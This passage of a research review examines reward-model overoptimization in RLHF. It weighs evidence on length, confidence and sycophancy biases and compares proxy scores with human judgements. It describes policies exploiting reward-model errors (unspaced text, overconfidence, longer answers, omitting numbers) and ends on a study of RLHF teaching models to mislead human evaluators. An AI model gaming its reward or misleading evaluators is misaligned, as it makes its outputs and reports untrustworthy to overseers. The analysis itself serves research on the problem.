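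Two features of the design make the results optimistic for such a project. The researchers used gold scores to find the best n, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so 600 comparisons covered just two prompts. The benefit of more data may therefore come partly from a greater variety of prompts. Instead of training a policy, they used best-of-n sampling and also reweighted existing answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning. They left tests with human preferences and policy training to future work.

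### Small policies trained with PPO

PPO can expose weaknesses in a reward model that best-of-n sampling doesn't. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares the two methods on its 1-billion-parameter Llama policy. The proxy reward models were trained on about 8,000 comparisons, each judged by several annotators. One Bradley–Terry model was trained only on which answer the majority preferred, and another on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. A third model predicted a mean and a variance for each answer's reward.

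All three reward models did about equally well in best-of-n sampling with up to 64 candidates, which limits KL to 3.2 nats. But under PPO, the gold score soon fell for the majority-vote model and for the model that predicted a variance. The paper doesn't report such a fall for the Bradley–Terry model trained on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Majority labels hide disagreement, so a reward model trained on them tends to give larger score differences than the annotators' opinions justify. PPO may therefore have gained more reward by exploiting the majority-vote model's errors, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

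Benchmark accuracy did not clearly predict the problem. On one standard test, the majority-vote model was more accurate than the model trained on shares (75.9% against 71.7%), but on another it was less accurate (57.1% against 59.3%). A good result in a mild best-of-n test also does not show that a reward model will withstand PPO.

Huang and colleagues saw a more severe failure in 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies. Two of their four PPO runs ended with KLs of about 50 and 85, and with higher rewards than the other two runs even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

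The numbers alone would not prove overoptimization, because the reward models and the judge, GPT-3.5, already disagreed before PPO began. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with human annotators on 63% of comparisons but with GPT-3.5 on only about 40%, which is worse than chance. Each random seed also appears to have had its own reward model, which makes rewards hard to compare across runs. The text itself is more convincing, because few readers would want a summary without spaces. The other two runs used the same recipe and did not fail in this way, so one successful run doesn't show that a recipe is safe.

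### Using several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score lower with the others. Researchers therefore train the policy on the average or median score of an ensemble of reward models, or on the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. Banerjee and colleagues' modified PPO, which made GPT-2 training more reliable, also used this disagreement.

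*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how different the reward models in an ensemble need to be. The researchers trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They then turned each version into five reward models, which differed only in the random seed for this second stage. An ensemble could therefore combine models with the same pretraining or with different pretraining. Each model's scores also had an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which would make a median across models meaningless. To reduce these offsets, the researchers added a term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

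Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But two models with different pretraining chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for conversational replies. Reinforcement learning made them disagree more, as the policy adapted to the one scoring it. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show how accurately it will score the answers of a policy trained against it.

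Using ensembles of reward models helped. A larger evaluator from the same family compared summaries chosen by 3-billion-parameter reward models with the SFT model's summaries. It rated the chosen summaries higher 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90% for an ensemble with different pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score often fell as training against a single reward model progressed. With ensembles of differently pretrained reward models, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size, 220 million parameters. That exception matters for small projects, which are likely to use reward models of about this size.

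The remaining failures came from errors that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the conversation replies in the preference data were lists, and annotators preferred replies with lists no more often than they rejected them. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

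Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces errors that differ between them, but not errors they all share. A penalty for disagreement doesn't catch shared errors either, because the models give similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are good for close decisions between familiar answers but can be too low for unfamiliar ones. All the models were trained on the same comparisons, so they may apply the same patterns to answers unlike those in the training data.

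Another remedy is to pause training, collect preferences on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. If developers do this k times at equal intervals, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts a gold score higher by βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same after each update, but did not test it.

### Is a gold score only another model's opinion?

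The gold score can fall even if people would like the answers at least as much, because the policy might have moved towards answers that the gold model underrates.

Gao and colleagues' gold model supplied every label, so their experiment shows how optimization affects an imperfect copy of that model, without the effects of inconsistent annotators or unclear instructions. Limited data and limited model size were enough to cause overoptimization, even with perfectly consistent labels. The experiment leaves out another source of error in human labels, the gap between what annotators choose and what developers want.

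The mechanism transfers to other setups better than the specific numbers do. A KL of 50 might be harmless with one reward model but make the answers much worse with another. Human ratings may also peak at a different KL than a gold score does, although Stiennon and colleagues observed a similar decline with human judges.

Gold models can also understate overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues compared their main evaluator, which was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not. PaLM 2's judgements showed more overoptimization, as one would expect if the main evaluator shared some of the proxies' errors.

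### What a short run may assume

Many small-model runs are short, like those of Haque and colleagues, but overoptimization can still affect them. If the researchers measured KL and found it low, they can reasonably assume that the policy still mostly writes answers the SFT model could have written, so a collapse into unreadable text is unlikely. A small number of steps doesn't justify this assumption by itself, because a high learning rate can move a policy far in a few steps. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty.

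Even when KL is low, some of the measured gain may not be real. From the first update, training favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so the proxy score can exaggerate the improvement long before the gold score peaks. With a weak reward model, the gold score may also peak early.

KL measures how far the policy is from the SFT model, which may differ from how far its answers are from the reward model's training data. If the reward model was trained on answers from much stronger models, as SAWYER's was, a policy that stays close to the SFT model may keep producing answers that the reward model could never score reliably.

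A small KL can also hide a large change in style. Suppose a policy writes lists in 8% of its replies and training raises this to 50%, as in the ensemble experiment. If nothing else changes, the KL is

0.5 log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.92) ≈ 0.61 nats,

less than best-of-n sampling uses when it picks from only four answers.

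## What do reward models score besides quality, and are small models more exposed?

Lists are one of several features that can raise an answer's score without making it more useful. Of these, researchers have studied length most closely, because it is easy to count and RLHF often makes answers longer.

### How much of a gain comes from longer answers?

*A Long Way to Go* separates the reward that PPO gained through longer answers from the reward it gained at equal length. The policies were Llama models with 7 billion parameters, larger than the small models discussed here. The researchers used three sets of preferences: WebGPT (people's choices between long answers to general questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped test answers from the SFT model and the policy by length, in bands 20 tokens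 wide. They then found the difference in mean score within each band and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

| Preferences | Mean length, SFT → PPO (tokens) | Gain in mean reward | Gain at equal length | Share of gain due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 73% |

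On WebGPT, answers became more than twice as long, and there was almost no gain when comparing answers of equal length. This estimate is rough, because few of the SFT model's answers were as long as the policy's. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and made the gain smaller, but length still accounted for about 85% of it. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less by writing longer answers.

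An invented example shows how the split works. Suppose training raises the mean score from 0.5 to 1.5.

| Length of answer | Share of SFT answers | Share of policy answers | SFT mean score | Policy mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 10% | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Long | 10% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |

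Within each band the policy gains only 0.1. The other 0.9 comes from writing more long answers, which already scored higher before training. In general, let q and p be the shares of SFT and policy answers in a band, and s and t their mean scores there. Then

total gain = Σ ½(p + q)(t − s) + Σ ½(p − q)(t + s),

where each sum runs over the bands. The first sum is the gain at equal length, and the second is the gain from the change in length.

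The answers in a band come from different prompts, so the arbitrary offsets between prompts don't cancel. A researcher who has both models' scores for each prompt can avoid this by fitting a line to the differences:

r_policy − r_SFT = a + b · (length_policy − length_SFT).

The constant a estimates the gain when both answers have the same length. But if the policy's answers are nearly always longer, a is an extrapolation. Neither method shows that the gain from length is worthless, since a longer answer may contain something the reader wanted to know.

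*A Long Way to Go* also describes policies trained with PPO to produce answers close to a target length, with no learned reward. Language models standing in for human judges preferred these policies to the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judges' preference for long answers may explain some of this result but can't explain all of it, because on WebGPT they chose the longest of eight SFT answers only 48% of the time, although it was longer on average than the length-trained policy's answer. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

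The length bias came mainly from the reward models, which exaggerated a weak pattern in their data. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the training comparisons, yet length and score correlated at 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Balancing the data so that length gave no advantage removed the correlation on WebGPT, but also cut the reward model's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing. The same method worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the SFT model's and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time.

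### Newer reward models and length

Reward models from 2025 and 2026 depend much less on length, and some now penalize it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or wordy. An older model from OpenAssistant, which also developed the scorer Pant used, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference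 for length, and apparently overcorrected.

On everyday prompts, the remaining effect of length is small. Across the five reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt was 0.10. *PIKA* (2025), a project on synthetic training data, reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five answers each, but this figure pools all the prompts, so it may partly reflect differences between them. The longest of the five answers received the highest score on 31% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

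Pooling answers across prompts can also make a correction look better than it is. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied a published length correction to five reward models. The average pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, all four of the newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. PPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more.

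Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty levels. With the largest penalty, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Confidence likely rose in part because hedging adds words and reward models tend to score it poorly. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell for the same reason.

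### Confidence and flattery

Reward models often score an answer higher when it expresses confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TAMING OVERCONFIDENCE IN LLMs* by making two copies of each answer from a public benchmark. The copies differed only in an added confidence rating, which was 7 to 10 out of 10 in one and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the original answer was good or bad.

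Policies trained with such rewards became overconfident. In tests with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, PPO generally improved accuracy but widened the gap between a policy's stated confidence and how often it was right. A rise in reward could therefore reflect both a real gain in accuracy and less reliable stated confidence.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. In the other, they changed the reward during PPO to

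r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r₀ is the answer's score with the confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of earlier scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence adds to the reward when the answer scores above average and subtracts from it otherwise. Both remedies reduced the calibration error while keeping accuracy about the same or better. The formula has a weakness, though, because r̄ comes from other prompts. If a reward model happens to give low scores to every answer to some prompt, the formula discourages confidence there even when the answer is right.

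More recent reward models still have this bias. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one.

Fein and colleagues also measured a form of flattery, in which a reward model prefers a user's wrong answer to the correct one. They selected questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Even the best of the five models then preferred the user's answer 24% of the time. Subtracting a single direction from the model's internal activity reduced the biases towards length and confidence, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

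### Small reward models

One reason small projects may be more exposed to these biases is that the reward model often starts as a copy of the same small SFT model, and may lack the capacity to learn more than surface features. Gao and colleagues' results support the point about size, since the gold score peaked lower with smaller proxies. Fein and colleagues' tests allow a more direct comparison, because two of their reward models shared a training recipe and a model family but differed in size.

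| Reward model | Parameters | Preferred the user's wrong answer | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen | 0.6 billion | 43% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 8 billion | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama | 8 billion | 31% | 0.35 |
| AllenAI-Llama | 8 billion | 58% | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.4 billion | 63% | 0.00 |

For the last column, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence mainly on questions where it could identify the correct answer, so the two would be highly correlated. The smaller Skywork-Qwen model did worse on both measures. But the 8-billion-parameter AllenAI model favoured answers that agreed with mistaken users more often than the 0.6-billion model, so training matters as well as size.

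*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested how the size of the judge affects policies trained to write stories. Language models judged pairs of stories, and the policies learned from their choices through repeated rounds of DPO. For policies with 4 billion parameters, larger judges that answered directly produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. This suggests that using a reward model no larger than the policy may limit how much the policy improves. However, the experiment used DPO rather than PPO, and a 32-billion-parameter model, not people, judged the outcome.

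*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that policies trained with PPO did worse when the reward model came from a different line of models. This gives no reason to think that copying the SFT model is itself a fault, and if anything suggests that a shared origin helps. However, the paper tested only 8-billion-parameter policies, so the advantage may not carry over to a policy of 100 million parameters.

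### Unfamiliar answers and weak policies

A second possible reason is that small projects often use preference data with answers from much stronger models. The reward model may then have to score weak, repetitive text unlike anything in its training data. The Pythia experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* support part of this claim, since the proxy trained only on other models' answers was much less accurate on the policy's own answers. But that policy has 2.8 billion parameters and writes far more fluently than one with 70 million. To test the claim on very small models, researchers would need people's preferences between those models' flawed answers.

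Reward models may also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models and correlated this with the answer's reward score. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. A policy could therefore raise its score a little by moving towards the phrasing of a language model whose style scores well. Reward model size made almost no difference, with average correlations of 0.12 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.09 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

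A third argument is that a small policy can learn to write longer answers or sound more confident, but has less capacity for facts and reasoning, so more of its gain might be style. This is plausible but largely untested. Huang and colleagues found that gains in summary quality, as judged by GPT-3.5, grew with model size. But they enlarged the policy and the reward model together, so either could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues saw almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization with DPO and similar methods at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so it is not confined to the smallest models. A good test would train policies of several sizes against one reward model and measure style and factual accuracy separately. Lamparth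 and colleagues measured both, but for only one size of policy.

### When a more accurate reward model gives a worse policy

Some experiments with small policies have found that making a reward model more accurate, the obvious remedy for bias, can make the results worse. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, which have about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models, based on Longformer, a network for long texts, scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers stopped training these reward models at different points, which gave accuracies from 64% to 77% for factuality and from below 50% to about 70% for the other two. They then ran PPO with each one. For all three policy sizes, the best results came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

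Three other reward models, not people, scored these results, with accuracies of 70% for relevance, 78% for factuality and 71% for completeness. They were barely more accurate than the best reward models used in training, and their errors could have affected which policy looked best. Chen and colleagues also searched many combinations of reward model and training length for the highest score, which tends to select runs that scored well partly by chance.

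Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting, but they did not isolate this cause. Reward models stopped at different points in training may also differ in the spread of their scores and in their accuracy on the policy's answers as those answers change. The experiments covered only one dataset and one type of reward model, so "moderate accuracy is best" would be a risky rule for other projects.

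Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal with a different method. They compared judges that reasoned in writing before choosing a story with judges that chose directly. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter evaluator. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from that evaluator. The exception was the smallest policy, so the reversal may not apply to the models that small projects most need guidance on.

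The contrast was especially sharp for one reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. Training had raised its agreement with the evaluator from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked higher, at a rating of 803, but then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with the original judge was rated 542. If the policies had been compared only at the end, the much less accurate judge would have looked better.

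The evaluator may have given the direct judges an advantage because, like them, it chose without writing out its reasoning and had learned by the same kind of training. If a policy exploited errors that the evaluator shared with the direct judges, the evaluator would have rated it too highly. Raychev and colleagues ran a limited check with a different judge model, but it was inconclusive.

### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

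Malik and colleagues offer broader evidence on whether accuracy predicts results. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, mainly tests whether a reward model gives the highest score to the one correct answer among four. They evaluated 113 reward models on it, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The benchmark score predicted performance on these tests well, with a correlation of 0.87.

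Benchmark scores predicted PPO results only roughly. Malik and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies with 17 of the reward models and measured each policy's average score on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor policies. But among reward models related to the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Reward models with a different origin often did much worse, even when their benchmark scores were high. The difference in origin could be small. The policy and some of the unsuitable reward models came from the same pretrained Llama model and differed only in their later training. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

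So a low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues recommend using a successful reward model's recipe to train a new one from a model related to the policy, instead of using the finished reward model directly.

Small reward models can do well on benchmarks. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained separate 400-million-parameter models for conversation, reasoning and safety. Together they scored 86.4% on the original RewardBench, compared with 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They matched the large model on reasoning (91.2% vs. 90.6%) but scored much lower on conversation (78.8% vs. 89.7%). A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three areas scored 75.6%.

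The comparison favours Pan's models, as she acknowledges, because they receive both answers at once and choose between them, while the usual test requires a separate score for each answer. PPO also needs a score for a single answer, so a project would have to adapt these models before using them, and Pan didn't test them in RLHF. A more direct example comes from RewardBench 2, where a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that scores answers one at a time reached 74.7%, slightly above the 73.1% of an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

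A project with a very small policy can also use a larger public reward model, as Lamparth and colleagues did when they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. This avoids the limits of a small reward model, but the larger one may have a different origin and may not have been trained on answers as weak as the policy's. Before training, researchers can have people compare a few hundred pairs of the SFT model's answers and check how often each candidate reward model agrees with their choices.

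## Do people agree with the scores where both were collected?

The best-known early evidence that RLHF can improve a small language model came from people comparing its answers with other answers. The researchers used reward scores to train their policies, but not to prove that the training had succeeded.

### Summaries that people preferred

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts for readers who could not see them. They measured how often hired annotators preferred each model's summary to the one the poster had written. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained with PPO, won 61% of these comparisons, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%.

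Annotators also rated the PPO policies above the supervised models on every quality they scored, most clearly on coverage. They gave full marks overall to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the posters' summaries.

Some of this advantage came from the policies learning to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the policies' lead over the posters' summaries shrank by about 5 percentage points. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and the supervised model of the same size. The policies had little room to add length, because the researchers kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and asked for summaries of at most 48 tokens.

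The experiment doesn't show that RLHF was the best use of the annotators' time. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have people spend as long writing example summaries to train a stronger SFT model.

### A small model that people preferred to GPT-3

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests, such as brainstorming, rewriting and answering questions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model answers. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

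This result measures more than the effect of PPO, because the original GPT-3 had not learned from example answers either. Annotators' preferences rose from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then to the SFT models, and finally to the PPO policies. Only the last increase, which was also clear, measures what reinforcement learning added. The small policy trained against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model as the larger ones, an advantage that many small projects lack.

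To check whether the policies had learned only the tastes of the 40 original annotators, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the original group's screening test. The new annotators preferred the policies to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. The researchers also divided the original annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the held-out group 69.6% of the time.

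Those accuracies may be close to the best possible. The annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. If they were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, a reward model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single annotator about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, that figure would be about 84%. The best possible accuracy lies between these values.

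Ouyang and colleagues used the reward score to choose their SFT models and relied on people to measure the results. Training the SFT models for more than one pass through the example answers made them worse at predicting held-out examples, which would normally be a reason to stop. But the extra training raised both the reward score and people's ratings, so the score was a better guide than prediction of held-out examples.

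People's preferences did not guarantee truthful answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully, human raters found most of the PPO policies slightly more truthful than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. It did slightly worse than the original GPT-3 of the same size, although annotators had preferred it to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

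### People's preferences peaked before the score did

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy before people stopped liking the results. They trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using different KL penalties, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. They compared the annotators' choices with the reward model's predicted preference rates.

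With light optimization, annotators liked the summaries more. With stronger optimization, they liked them less, while the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually the predictions correlated negatively with people's choices, so someone choosing among the most heavily optimized policies by score would have tended to pick the worse ones. Gao and colleagues later found the same pattern in their gold-reward experiments, which used a model in place of the annotators.

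ROUGE also became less reliable as the policy improved. In Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, it matched annotators' preferences on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the PPO policy, which is chance level. The reward models still matched annotators' preferences on 62% of the PPO pairs. A fall in ROUGE after PPO, like those in Haque and colleagues' small-model runs, is therefore weak evidence that people would like the answers less.

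### A 125-million-parameter model on programming questions

*Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring* (Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk, 2024) combined reward scores, text measures and human labels for a much smaller model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk trained it to answer Python questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. They used 6,946 examples for training and 1,000 more recent ones for validation, and left out questions and answers containing code because they had no good way to measure the quality of generated code.

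The votes replaced annotators' choices. One reward model, which the paper calls the regression model, learned to predict an answer's votes, adjusted for the number of answers to the question. A second, contrastive model learned from pairs of answers with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. PPO was stable with the regression model but produced repetitive, incoherent text with the contrastive model. All the results for the trained policy therefore come from PPO with the regression model, and the contrastive model provides a second set of scores.

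For each validation question, the researchers sampled ten answers from each model. The table gives the average score of all ten answers and the average of the best score for each question. SacreBLEU, like ROUGE, measures shared wording with a reference answer, while BertScore uses a language model to estimate similarity of meaning.

| Measure | SFT, average | RLHF, average | SFT, best of ten | RLHF, best of ten |
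|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression reward | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.375 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive reward | −0.017 | 0.396 | 2.861 | 2.819 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| SacreBLEU | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| BertScore | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.958 | 0.959 |

After RLHF, mean reward rose on both reward models, but the best of ten answers scored slightly lower on both. The policy seems to have produced fewer low-scoring answers without getting better at producing high-scoring ones. The measures of wording and meaning hardly changed. SFT contributed more than PPO to the total gain, raising the regression reward from −0.148 to 0.126.

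The rise in the contrastive reward is the stronger evidence because that model was not used to train this policy, but the two reward models had a lot in common. Both started from the same SFT model and learned from the same votes and from 6,872 answers that the SFT model had written. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had found most such answers uninformative or wrong, so they scored them around −0.5 for the regression model and added them to the contrastive model's comparisons.

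These additions may have made the reward models' task too easy. Only 1,804 comparisons were between two answers from Stack Overflow users. If each generated answer added one comparison, nearly four-fifths of the total compared a person's answer with GPT-Neo's. A reward model could then do well just by learning to tell human writing from GPT-Neo's, which may be why the two reward models reached validation accuracies of 93% and 95%. A higher score after PPO might mean that the policy's answers were more useful, or only that they sounded more like Stack Overflow. The two reward models' rankings of the answers also had little correlation with each other, even though both models' average scores rose after PPO.

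### What the usefulness labels measured

Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk labelled the answers to 100 of the questions themselves, as useful or not useful for solving the problem. To test the automatic measures against these labels, they sorted each question's ten answers by a measure such as ROUGE-1 and found the position of the highest-placed useful answer. The question scored 1 if that answer came first, a half if it came second, a third if it came third, and so on, or 0 if none of the answers was useful. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over the questions.

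| Measure used for sorting | Original model's answers | SFT model's answers | RLHF model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.409 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.401 | 0.445 | 0.422 |
| Regression reward | 0.402 | 0.387 | 0.430 |
| Contrastive reward | 0.430 | 0.379 | 0.353 |

ROUGE-1 was best at ranking useful answers near the top for the original model and the SFT model. For the RLHF model's answers, the regression reward came first, 0.008 ahead of ROUGE-2. That lead is negligible, because with 100 questions the standard error of each average could be as large as 0.05. ROUGE, a simple count of shared words, did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of examples, but it can't score answers to questions that have no reference answer.

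The published results do not show whether RLHF made the answers more useful than SFT did. Mean reciprocal rank depends both on how many useful answers a model writes and on how well the measure sorts them, so comparing the columns doesn't show which model is better. A question can earn at most 1 point, and only if it has a useful answer, so at least 45% of questions must have had one among the SFT model's ten answers, and at least 43% among the RLHF model's. The true shares could be much higher, and either model could be ahead.

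Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk conclude that RLHF outperformed SFT, but their evidence consists of reward scores and small changes in SacreBLEU and BertScore. The labels cover both models' answers to the same questions, so reporting the share of useful answers from each model would have tested this claim directly.

There is little direct human evidence on very small models. The human ratings in Ramamurthy and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment covered only sentiment and coherence. A limited search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which people compared a model of under 3 billion parameters before and after RLHF. Haque and colleagues note that RLHF has received little attention in models of 70 to 500 million parameters, and that research on small models has concentrated on SFT and on alternatives to RLHF such as DPO. One such study, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization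 in Small Language Models* (2026), measured accuracy and found that DPO improved only marginally on strong SFT.

### Annotators preferred a 7-billion-parameter policy

Evidence from a larger model shows that people can prefer an RLHF policy even when the reward score is a poor guide to its training. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models in English and Chinese. With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the higher-scoring policies better. The policies had learned patterns that earned unusually high scores, and their answers had become longer and more predictable.

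The researchers then made several changes to PPO to keep training stable, including limiting extreme rewards and applying a KL penalty to each token. Annotators compared the resulting English policy with its SFT model on new prompts. On harmlessness prompts, they preferred the policy 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time, and called the rest ties. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the policy 44% of the time and the SFT model 30% of the time. GPT-4's judgements were broadly similar.

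These comparisons show a large gain in harmlessness and a smaller one in helpfulness, which a single reward score would not have separated. Zheng and colleagues warn that the reward score "cannot reliably serve as an indicator" of RLHF performance during training. For example, when they allowed a wider range of rewards, policies reached higher scores without doing better in human evaluation. They recommend also watching answer length, perplexity and KL, which changed noticeably when the score and human judgement diverged.

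Reward-model accuracy was not a sufficient check either. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate as after a complete pass through the data, but policies trained with the 200-step version were unsatisfactory.

The researchers also examined comparisons where the reward models' scores conflicted most strongly with people's preferences. In Chinese, the reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, some with invented facts. In English, it gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. When one user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, people preferred a reply that asked for more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that confidently misdescribed the dish. People chose the more honest answer here, but they can't always recognize a false one.

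### When approval rises without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people's approval of answers rises faster than their correctness. They used models of about 7 billion parameters and two tasks with known solutions. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's tests. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after PPO.

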